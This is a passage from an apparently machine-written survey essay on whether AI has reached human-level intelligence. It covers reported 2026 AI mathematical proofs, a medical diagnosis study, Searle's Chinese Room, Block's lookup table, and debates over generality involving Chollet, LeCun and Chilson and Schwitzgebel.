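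Elisa Freschi, also at Daily Nous, argues that children learn from so much less data than models that they must recognise patterns differently. David Duffy doubts that needing more data makes the two processes too different to compare. Models can also learn quickly in some circumstances. A contributor to Leiter Reports points to studies in which models pick up new patterns from examples in a prompt.

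### New results in mathematics

Between September and December 2026, AI systems produced several results that belong in the superhuman tier, or at least near it.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wondered whether the equations allow a fluid that starts moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that they do. The fluid begins at rest, and a smooth outside force acts on it. A vortex forms, spirals inward and stretches long and thin, speeding up without limit while its energy stays finite. This resolves one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000.

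OpenAI ran many copies of an unreleased model, significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, as agents that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages. Researchers asked some groups of agents to prove that the motion always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. Nearly 100 agents first took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. The researchers then moved agents from other problems, gave them the Euler solution and passed the most useful ideas between groups.

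The successful group had about 10,000 agents, and it found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. In that time, the agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

People contributed a good deal to this work. OpenAI's researchers chose the problems and decided where to concentrate the agents. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls the result a milestone and attributes it to mathematicians and AI models working together.

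OpenAI had also started the project after hearing a rumour, which it later connected to Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. The two had solved a version of the Euler problem with help from AI, following an approach that Scientific American traces to the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw this work before its release, but it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

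On November 20, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how much the number of primes below a given number can differ from a standard estimate. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting, and Anthropic's model Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

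The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, and a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the proof is correct, based on four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several separately written programs checked the proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) points out that none of this explains why the hypothesis is true.

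Anthropic followed this on December 2 with a solution to the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that moves every point of a space in a linear way. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (one in which lengths and angles are defined) must map some smaller closed subspace, other than the zero point alone, into itself. A counterexample shows that the answer is no. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that Anthropic credits an internal Claude model with the work, and that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and improved the presentation. The Lean version passed three independent checkers.

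These results make it hard to maintain one of the ten objections, that language models are "stochastic parrots" which only recombine patterns from their training data and must therefore fail on truly new problems. In February, a contributor to Leiter Reports argued that models can only interpolate between examples they were trained on, but added that most human work, including science, is interpolation too. If models can only interpolate, then interpolation was enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote a post titled "The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis", which Torres includes in a collection of reactions.

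### A direct comparison with doctors

Unlike the mathematical results, Microsoft's study of medical diagnosis, published in *Science* on October 22, has a human control group. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) introduces the system, MAI-DxO, in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. They question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis, taking the cost of each test into account.

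*Better Than a Doctor* (Park, 2026, in Korean) reports that the system was right on 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians were right on 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet search. On cases from US emergency departments, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

The physicians were generalists working alone. Sizov (2026), in *Microsoft Says Its AI Outperforms Doctors at Diagnosing Complex Cases*, an article in Ukrainian, notes that specialists or teams usually handle cases this hard, and the study did not include them. The simulation also did not establish what would happen to real patients, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Microsoft has arranged a study at a Boston hospital to find out. Sizov also reports that much of the improvement came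 from stronger underlying models, with the best results from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This supports the case for generality, since these are general-purpose models, not specialised medical ones.

### Has AI reached the superhuman tier?

In mathematics, AI systems have made the kind of discovery that the superhuman tier requires. They have solved problems that the best experts had failed to solve for generations, although people closely guided two of the three efforts. Consistent superiority is harder to establish from famous successes. OpenAI tried every open Millennium Prize Problem but then moved its agents to the most promising one, so the experiment shows little about how they would have done on the rest. However, Torres mentions that OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt, which makes luck an unlikely explanation. In medicine, the Microsoft study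 does not settle the question because it did not test leading experts.

It is also unclear what counts as one system. AGI Society points out that a model other than GPT-6 Astra solved Navier–Stokes, so the proof is not evidence of what Astra can do alone. In February, a contributor to Leiter Reports had asked why anyone should treat a model as one thing, when they could equally pick out a single conversation with it or all of its activity together.

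This would not trouble Kurzweil, who expected machines to pool their computing power. It is more of a problem for an argument that compares AI with individual people. Ten thousand agents exchanging millions of messages are more like a large research institute than a person, and nobody expects one person to match an institute. This is less of a problem for the expert tier, so the February argument is stronger there.

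### What Brockman and Huang said

The September declarations were bolder than the *Nature* article and came with much less argument. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that, at a briefing about GPT-6 Astra, Greg Brockman told journalists it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He thought people would look back in a couple of years and date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. He stressed Astra's ability to operate a computer, working through spreadsheets, forms and web pages. In an interview that AGI Society quotes, he was more direct: "For me personally, I do think we're there." On September 7, Jensen Huang wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived".

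Neither gave a definition or a test, so it is hard to know what would prove them wrong. Both had a commercial interest in the claim, because OpenAI makes Astra and Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI. Brockman publicised Astra's high score on ARC-AGI-3, but the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs that test, said it was not claiming Astra was AGI. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

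Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that OpenAI's own definitions would not have helped much. The company's charter defines AGI as systems that work autonomously and outperform people at most economically valuable work. Johnson objected that wages, regulation and social choices determine which work is economically valuable, and that this standard neglects care and ethical judgement. OpenAI has also described AGI as "generally smarter than humans", without specifying which humans, which tasks or what tools. Johnson did not believe that Astra was AGI because there was no stable definition to judge it by, though the lack of a definition seems a better reason to withhold judgement than to say no.

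Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, objected on different grounds. He would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive abilities, and he expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not. Chen and colleagues could answer that general intelligence does not require universality. But nearly everyone can do what an eight-year-old can, so a standard based on individual people should treat failures at such tasks as more serious than gaps in advanced number theory, which most people do not know.

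The Leiter Reports discussion includes an example from February, when the economist Gary Smith asked several models to draw a possum and label its parts. They drew the animal well but placed the labels more or less at random. Another contributor thought the mislabeling was an engineering problem that would disappear within one to three years.

### A tangle of abilities

*Turing cycles*, a short response to Chen and colleagues, criticises the question of whether AI has human-level intelligence more than their answer to it. It describes human-level intelligence as a set of closely connected abilities and warns that people easily mistake such a set for a single thing, as the history of intelligence testing shows. On this view, AI has human-level intelligence in one sense but not in another.

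A contributor to Leiter Reports makes a similar point about the word "game". Suppose we met aliens whose favourite pastime was staring at a rock. People could argue endlessly about whether this was a game, because the word has no exact definition and nobody had needed one for such a case. The contributor thinks AI also calls for new categories. Others in the discussion replied that a concept can be useful without an agreed definition, and that research on human intelligence has been successful enough to justify taking the concept seriously.

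AI's abilities are now so uneven that whether it counts as human-level depends largely on which tasks are chosen. If it were about equally good at everything, almost any way of weighing its abilities would give the same answer, and the confusion would matter less. Brockman was thinking mainly of work people do on a computer, and Walsh of everything an eight-year-old can do, so both could be right about Astra.

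## The view that intelligent behaviour does not prove a mind

Some philosophers think that no number of completed tasks could show that a machine has a mind. They are arguing about strong AI in Searle's sense, not Kurzweil's.

### The Chinese Room

Searle used a thought experiment in 1980 to argue that intelligent behaviour does not prove a mind. He knew no Chinese, and he imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for which symbols to hand out in response to others. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. The people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the symbols he hands back answers. If the rules are good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, even though he doesn't understand the Chinese. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but in that case he understands what he reads.

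The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A computer running a program only manipulates symbols according to their form.
2. A person could carry out the same manipulations, and give the same answers, without understanding Chinese.
3. Running the program is therefore not enough for understanding Chinese. Since nothing here depends on the details of the program, no program is enough.

Searle added the premise that brains produce understanding through their physical and chemical powers. A machine would need equivalent powers, not just the right program, to understand.

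Searle thought that machines could think, since people are machines of a kind, and that Martians with a different chemistry might think too. He considered it an empirical question whether other materials could produce thought, like whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. He denied only that a program could produce thought on its own. He saw no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything, just as a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* identifies the argument's target as functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role and not by the material that plays that role.

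### The systems reply and the robot reply

The most common objection, the systems reply, is that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. The system includes the man, the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols.

Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and do the work in his head, outside the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some people say that he would then contain two subsystems, one for each language. Searle replied that the two are nothing alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. He also thought that anyone who accepted the reply would have to attribute understanding to far too many things, since at some level of description a stomach processes information as well.

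Searle's memorising answer assumes that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing inside him can. But parts of a person do things that the person knows nothing about. The immune system, for instance, can respond differently to different viruses even if the person has never heard of them. That isn't understanding, but it shows that Searle needs a further reason to conclude that nothing inside the man understands Chinese.

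The robot reply is that a computer's symbols would be about something if the computer were put in a robot with a camera and working limbs. Searle pointed out that this already gives up the thesis he was attacking, since it accepts that shuffling symbols is not enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching shapes. His answer has the same weakness as before, because it again looks for understanding in the man.

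### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block offered an argument that doesn't depend on what a man in a room would understand. He asks the reader to consider every conversation that two people could type in an hour, which is an enormous but finite number. A large team of programmers picks out all the conversations in which one party's contributions are sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and records them on tape.

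When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. It can answer anything the judge might say sensibly. Yet in Block's view it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every answer in advance. He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other.

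Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, disputes this and attributes the lack of intelligence in Block's machine, which gives recorded answers, to its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. Block had considered whether the machine's inability to discuss recent news might give it away. He replied that a person can be intelligent and know nothing about current events.

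Block's machine would be too large to build. He took an estimate of 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical twenty-word sentences and supposed, arbitrarily, that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, so the machine would need about 10<sup>1500</sup> recordings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answered that this doesn't matter for a claim about what intelligence *is*. If intelligence simply means the capacity to respond sensibly, a machine that could never be built is still a counterexample, as long as the idea of it involves no contradiction.

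That is right, but it leaves a lot open about machines that could actually be built. A machine of feasible size can't store an answer to everything, so it has to work most answers out. Block allowed that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems could have an intelligence of its own. The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avoid such an explosion of possibilities. Block replied that anyone who adds this to the definition of intelligence has agreed with him that inner processing matters. He also thought a smaller table with some conversational tricks might match ordinary people, who get bored and misread things.

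Language models do store a great deal. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, note that GPT-4 probably learned from trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and that its training text may have included the answers to some of the tests it passed. They therefore treat the idea that a model is only a lookup table as a null hypothesis. They think the evidence is good enough to reject it, because models can blend patterns from their training text into something new. Trillions of tokens would also cover only a negligible fraction of 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations.

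The philosopher Tim Maudlin revived Block's argument at Daily Nous in February 2026. He thinks the argument requires only that an unintelligent system can produce the right behaviour, whatever its size. In his view, language models prove that such a system can be smaller than the universe. But that assumes language models are unintelligent, which is what the two sides disagree about.

### Kurzweil's answer to Searle

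Kurzweil and Searle argued directly in May 1999, when *The New York Review of Books* printed Kurzweil's letter about Searle's review of one of Kurzweil's books, and Searle's response. Kurzweil developed his side of the argument in the ninth chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*.

Kurzweil's main point is a version of the systems reply. He compared the man in the room to a computer's central processing unit, which carries out the instructions, and argued that the understanding is spread across the whole program and the billions of notes the man would have to make. "I understand English," Kurzweil wrote, "but none of my neurons do." He also rewrote a passage in which Searle said that a computer just shuffles meaningless symbols. His version, which replaces "computer" with "human brain" and the symbols with concentrations of neurotransmitters (the chemicals that carry signals between neurons),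 implies that brains understand nothing.

The comparison with neurons is a good answer to anyone who argues that a system can't understand because none of its parts do, but it shows only that a computer might understand. It doesn't refute Searle's premise that brains have causal powers which a program lacks. But, as Kurzweil complained, Searle could not say what those powers are or how to detect them in a machine.

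Kurzweil also thought the picture of a man with slips of paper was misleading about scale. A program that could answer any question in Chinese would have to be about as complex as a brain, and the man would need millions of years to run it. Searle replied that he had never supposed anyone could do it, and that billions of meaningless steps are no better than a few. Still, Kurzweil has a point. Nobody has any experience of a rulebook that size, which is a reason to doubt the intuition that a man with a rulebook doesn't amount to a Chinese speaker.

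Two of Kurzweil's other arguments are less convincing. He wrote that a competent questioner would quickly expose a machine that didn't understand, so Searle contradicts himself by imagining perfect answers without understanding. But this assumes that good answers require understanding, and Block's machine is a counterexample, at least in principle. Kurzweil also objected that Searle had in mind old-fashioned programs that follow rules about symbols, whereas newer systems organise themselves as brains do. But a neural network on an ordinary computer is still a program, and the man in the room could do its multiplications by hand.

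Kurzweil wanted a "functionally equivalent" re-creation of the brain, rather than a simulation or the original. He compared it to a well-designed artificial stomach, which would really digest a pizza. Searle asked which function the re-creation would reproduce. A pocket calculator is equivalent to a person at producing the answers to sums, but it doesn't have the conscious thoughts that go with them.

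### The objections of 2026

Chen and colleagues, who argued in *Nature* that human-level AI is here, infer intelligence from behaviour because that is how people judge one another. Searle answered a similar argument in 1980. He said the issue was what he is attributing to other people when he says they have minds, not how he knows that they have them.

The philosopher Edward Feser sides with Searle in his reply to Chen and colleagues. He holds that performance can't distinguish real abstract reasoning from an imitation of it. The best response is that real reasoning should leave traces. When a model finds a long, valid proof that nobody had found before, something in it has to get from each step to the next. Researchers can also look inside the model. One contributor to Leiter Reports suggests asking whether a model carries out a recognisable algorithm, which researchers can test by altering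 its internal workings, and whether it has a systematic model of the world. The contributor cites evidence on both sides of the second question. Feser could insist that real understanding is something more than this, but then it's hard to see what could count as evidence for it in a machine.

Alfredo Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter published in *Nature* in April, objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as black boxes and judge both by their output. Vannacci thinks only people are black boxes. Human intelligence is the natural phenomenon from which people got the concept of intelligence, and nobody fully understands how it works. When we call a person intelligent, we have no rival explanation of what they do. Engineers built language models, however, and know that they work by predicting the next token from statistics. Vannacci thinks this principle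 explains a model's behaviour well enough without adding intelligence. On this view, human-level AI remains possible, but showing that it exists would take evidence that the known mechanism can't fully account for what a system does.

Vannacci adds in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, a longer version in Italian, that a complex system need not be mysterious. In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) also reject the idea that neural networks are black boxes and call such talk "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst".

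"It predicts the next token" describes what the training rewards, but explains little about how the trained network does it. Natural selection rewarded leaving descendants, but that doesn't explain how anyone does algebra. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) points out that one could equally call a model a mere number cruncher. Anyone who thinks the training objective justifies the richer description "next-token predictor" has reason to consider somewhat richer descriptions too. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that a system lacks a mental ability because its workings can also be described in simpler, less flattering terms.

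Vannacci's standard of proof is also too strict. If neuroscientists fully worked out the brain's mechanism, it would account for everything people do, but nobody would conclude that people had never been intelligent. Vannacci could reply that people still count as intelligent because the concept of intelligence comes from them. That would mean a known mechanism doesn't rule out intelligence, so the objection has to depend on how a model's mechanism differs from ours.

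The objection is still partly right. Maudlin argues that when we infer a mind from behaviour, we should consider everything we know, including where the behaviour came from. A shopper can identify fruit at a glance, but should look more closely after learning that the shop also sells convincing fakes. A model trained on human writing would probably talk about its thoughts and feelings whether or not it had any, so such talk is weak evidence of a mind. The origin of a new proof matters much less, because the proof is just as valid whatever produced it.

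### What depends on having a mind

Whether a machine thinks or is conscious is a different question from whether it can do what people do. Searle's argument assumes a program that answers as well as a native speaker, so it can't show that a machine will fall short of human performance, and a perfect performance wouldn't refute it. Even Kurzweil, who expected people to accept that machines are conscious, conceded that no objective measurement can establish that they are.

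Most of the third-revolution claim is about performance. People can judge whether hardware matches the brain, whether software reaches human level and whether this happens by 2029 without settling what a machine understands. The threshold depends on a mind only if the definition includes consciousness, and Kurzweil's did not. Most of the expected effects don't depend on a mind either. A drug designed by a mindless machine would still work, and a hostile machine without experiences would be just as dangerous. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) maintains that if "real" understanding makes no difference to behaviour, it need not concern us, which seems right for these parts of the claim.

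Whether machines can have minds matters for what Kurzweil expected to happen to people. In the book that Searle reviewed, Kurzweil predicted that people would move their minds onto computers, live on as software and become immortal by keeping backups. If Searle is right, the software could talk exactly like the person and say that the transfer had worked, even though the person was dead. The same doubt affects Kurzweil's claim that the machines of the 2040s will be an extension of humanity. If they have no minds, the Singularity would multiply the world's problem-solving ability enormously without adding to anyone's understanding or experience.

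## The view that today's AI is not general, or that nothing is

Many people who doubt that human-level AI has arrived are willing to judge machines by what they do. Some of them think current systems still lack an ability that general intelligence requires. Others think generality is the wrong thing to look for, because people don't have it either. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, holds both views, which is one reason people confuse them. A missing ability would mean that machines haven't yet crossed the threshold in Kurzweil's forecast, but if nothing is general, the threshold itself may be poorly defined.

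### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that most tests of AI measure skill, which is the wrong thing to measure. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, developers can bring a system to almost any level of skill at one task, however badly it copes with others.

People rarely notice this problem when they judge one another, because nobody is born knowing chess, and a person who plays it well must have used some general ability to learn it. A chess program's skill may instead come from the intelligence of its programmers. Chollet also uses this point to answer the complaint that critics raise the standard for intelligence whenever a machine masters something. He thinks skill at a single task never showed intelligence in a machine, unless the task was to learn many new things.

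Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills across a range of tasks. The measure accounts for priors (what the system has built in at the start), experience (the data or practice it gets) and how far new situations differ from those it has practised on. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) simplifies this to the speed of acquiring a skill divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure required.

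Suppose two programs start out knowing only the rules of a new board game, and both learn to win six games out of ten against a good club player. Program A needed 100 practice games and program B needed a million. They score the same on a test of skill, but A is far more intelligent on Chollet's measure because it needed far less experience. If the rules change and each program has to learn as much again, A recovers after another 100 games and B after another million. But if A's programmer had secretly written in a winning strategy, A's quick progress would show very little, which is why Chollet's definition counts priors as well as experience.

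*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that this kind of efficiency is a sign of intelligence but questions whether it is all that people mean by the word. That seems right. As Chen and colleagues pointed out, a chess master who learned slowly is still a chess master.

The definition is also hard to apply to a language model. If training counts as experience, the model is a very inefficient learner, because it has read trillions of words. If training counts as prior knowledge, the model can look efficient, because it can sometimes learn a new task from a few examples. The definition also accounts for prior knowledge, so the training still counts against the model. But evolution gave people a great deal at birth too, and nobody has a good way to measure that in the same units as a model's training. Chollet's test, ARC, tries to avoid this problem by relying only on knowledge close to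 what people are born with.

### What current systems may lack

AI systems can need far more practice than people to learn the same skill. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, an essay from November 2025, gives the example of AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated recorded human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. A professional who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have about 23 years of practice, so people learn the game at least 2,500 times as fast. AlphaStar is an old system and not a language model, so the exact ratio doesn't apply to today's language models, but they also need far more text than a child hears.

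Kurzweil's partial answer is that only one machine has to learn a skill the slow way before others can copy it. This works well for chess or French, which have plenty of material to learn from and change little, but less well where material is scarce. There are almost no recordings of psychotherapy sessions, for example, and most business negotiations are private. A person can learn these jobs from a modest amount of practice, but a system that needs thousands of times as much may never get enough.

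AlphaStar also stopped learning when its training ended. Some top players suspected that it stopped rising in the rankings because it kept facing the same few opponents, who worked out how to beat it. Language models have a similar limitation. A model can pick up a pattern during a conversation, but this doesn't change the network's connections, so the next conversation starts without it. Developers can have the model keep notes, but notes don't fully replace the memory of having done a job.

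The mathematical proofs of 2026 refute the essay's claim that no language model has produced a single correct and new idea in any academic field. The essay uses this claim as evidence that these systems barely generalise. It also puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below one in a thousand, an estimate that is hard to justify without one of its main supports.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, probably the best-known critic of language models, puts more weight on reliability. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied to the *Nature* article in February 2026 with *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, which argued that the article confused high scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, with flexibility in the real world. Developers can often game benchmarks, and flexibility has always been central to the idea of AGI. Capraro added, in a summary reproduced in *AGI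 has NOT been achieved* (2026), that claims of AGI had changed the definition, which was originally about robustness, generalisation and reliability. This complaint has some merit, since Goertzel and Pennachin's early definition required adaptability.

Marcus's technical argument is older than language models. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he describes neural networks as function approximators and says that approximating a function is different from learning it. For example, a network trained to double numbers up to a thousand might get all of those right but fail at a million, while a child who has grasped the rule would get that right too. Researchers call the general problem distribution shift, where a system does worse on cases that differ from those in its training data.

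LeCun gives a different argument that models are unreliable, which *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), a paper he co-wrote, cites. If a model goes wrong with probability *e* at each step, its chance of completing *n* steps correctly is (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With an error rate of 1%, it completes 100 steps correctly 37% of the time, but 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts.

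The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't go back and fix them. On those assumptions, a model with any realistic error rate would have no hope of writing a proof as long as the Riemann hypothesis would likely need. But the proof checker Lean rejects faulty lines, so the model can try again. Models will therefore probably stay unreliable longest in work that no program can check, such as giving legal advice or looking after a patient.

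In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (November 2026), Marcus still considers language models unreliable and cites studies in which companies get little return from them, though he acknowledges an argument that things are improving. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reports his view that language models are preparation for some other technology that could achieve AGI.

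If these critics are right, Kurzweil's threshold still makes sense, but machines have not crossed it. The range of human intelligence includes learning a new job, so a machine that can't do that falls short, however many jobs it can already do. The 2029 date would then depend on someone finding the missing methods in time, since cheaper computing alone would not be enough.

### What AI researchers thought in 2025

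Such doubts were common among researchers in early 2025. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, ran a survey for a report on the field's future. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

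The AAAI (2025) survey had 475 respondents. Two-thirds worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, so the companies that build the largest models had little weight in the result. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. Only 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body, so the 76% may come from fewer than 475 people.

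The question was narrower than some reports suggest, because it did not cover whether AGI is possible or when it will come. A researcher who expected one new idea to produce AGI by 2028 could consistently have answered "very unlikely". Many respondents did think something new was needed. About 62% thought symbolic techniques, which use explicit rules and logic, would have to make up at least half of any system that reasoned at human level. The panel behind the report also found current systems weak at long-term planning, continual learning, remembering particular events and reasoning about causes.

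Since then, AI systems have solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics, but that doesn't show whether the 76% were wrong. Developers have built larger models, but they have also given them tools and set thousands of agents to work together, and respondents would disagree about whether that is scaling or a new approach. Lean is a symbolic system, so a neural network writing a proof in Lean is close to the mix of neural and symbolic methods that many of them had in mind.

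Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has become more optimistic about AGI. In January he said that current systems were "nowhere near" it (Fortune, 2026). By June, according to Stanford GSB (2026), he thought it was very close. LeCun has changed his view much less. The Decoder reports his view that language models aren't intelligent, because real intelligence means solving new problems without prior training. Taken literally, this definition is too strict, since mathematicians also train for years before they solve an open problem.

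### Are people general?

LeCun also objects to the word "general". In December 2025 he called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast, and Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). The paper by Goldfeder and colleagues, published two months later, sets out LeCun's argument in full.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, and that people seem general to themselves because they can't see what they are missing. They conclude that people in general are bad at chess, and that even Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human player ever, is good only by human standards, since ordinary computer programs beat him easily. They add that many animals can do things that people can't do well, such as echolocation.

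They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no learning method is best for every problem. A method does well by making assumptions that suit some problems, and those assumptions make it worse at others. A system with limited resources must also divide them among its tasks, so one that tried to learn infinitely many would have almost nothing left for each. They argue that the AI that folds proteins "should not be the AI that folds our laundry", and give the example of AlphaFold, which made great progress in predicting the shapes of proteins because its designers built it for that.

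Hassabis, with Elon Musk's support, answered that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence would mean acting well in every environment a computer could simulate. A general intelligence only has to be able to *learn* anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and Hassabis thinks the human brain can do this.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people always have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They are right that the fraction is tiny. A rule that gives a yes-or-no answer based on ten yes-or-no facts has to cover 1,024 combinations, so there are 2<sup>1024</sup> such rules, or more than 10<sup>308</sup>. But almost all of them are random lists of answers with no pattern to learn. Failing to learn those is little evidence about whether people are general in any sense that matters.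 The same objection applies when people use the no free lunch theorem to draw conclusions about a world full of patterns.

The evidence on specialised machines is mixed as well. AlphaFold supports the paper's argument, but Microsoft's diagnostic system improved mainly because the general-purpose models inside it improved. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that a broad model can match a specialist if it develops specialised parts internally. That may be true, but it makes their claim hard to test, because they could describe any successful general model that way.

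They propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that can learn to outdo people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns, much as Chollet would, though they object to his calling the result general. This goal is hardly more modest than AGI, since it covers everything people can do and more, but it doesn't require a system to do all of it from the start.

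Kurzweil could accept most of this, because his threshold is the range of human intelligence, whether or not that range counts as general. The paper poses a bigger challenge to his account of how machines would reach that threshold. If specialised systems keep outperforming general ones, separate systems might together cover the full human range without any single machine passing his test. The practical effects could still be enormous, as Goldfeder and colleagues emphasise, since people are very useful without being general.

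### Intelligence without a single scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel reject the idea that AI progresses along a line from narrow AI through human level to superintelligence. As an example of this view, they quote Kurzweil's prediction that narrow AI would gradually become less narrow.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel understand intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are many goals and environments, and a system can be good at some and bad at others. To combine these abilities into one score, somebody has to decide how to divide up the tasks and how much each counts. Suppose a person scores 50 at both mathematics and housework, while a machine scores 100 at mathematics and 20 at housework. If the two count equally, the machine averages 60 and beats the person.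 If housework counts three times as much, the machine averages 40 and loses. They think no set of weights is correct, so any overall score, including the one that *A Definition of AGI* derives from human psychological tests, is partly arbitrary.

A single score is more useful for people than for AI, because a person who does well on one mental test tends to do well on others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that even human intelligence is one thing, and they see no reason to expect the same correlations in a machine. They call AI a "strange intelligence", which can combine superhuman insight with mistakes hardly any person would make.

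Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image-recognition program that was right about the original gets the altered one wrong. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that such programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people don't notice. Critics had taken the mistakes as proof that the programs understand nothing, but people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence.

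Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore think that a bizarre failure at an easy task doesn't show that a system is unintelligent, and that a high IQ score doesn't show that it has broad abilities. This is a good reply to anyone who concluded from a badly labelled drawing of a possum that a system is unintelligent. But it doesn't show that the system is human-level, because a machine could be extremely intelligent and still be unable to do things that nearly every person can do.

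A machine that does at least as well as an average adult at every task on a list also does at least as well overall, however anyone weights the tasks. People can still argue about which tasks belong on the list, but Kurzweil's threshold makes sense if "matching the range of human intelligence" means doing at least this well on every task. A machine would cross that threshold only when its weakest ability reached human level, and by then it would be far ahead at most other things. Kurzweil's 2024 book describes much the same situation, with an AI that has to hide its superior abilities to pass the Turing test.

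Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that machines will ever match every human ability, because machines have different data and a different design from humans. This argument is weaker than the one about scales, because a different design is a good reason to expect different weaknesses, but not to expect any particular weakness to last.

Their objection is more damaging to Kurzweil's claims about the period after the threshold. They point out that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless there is a scale for it to grow on. Kurzweil predicts that human intelligence will multiply by millions or billions by the 2040s. He can measure the growth of computing power in calculations per second, but nobody knows what it would mean for a mind to be a million times as intelligent as a person.

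## Whether passing the Turing test would settle it

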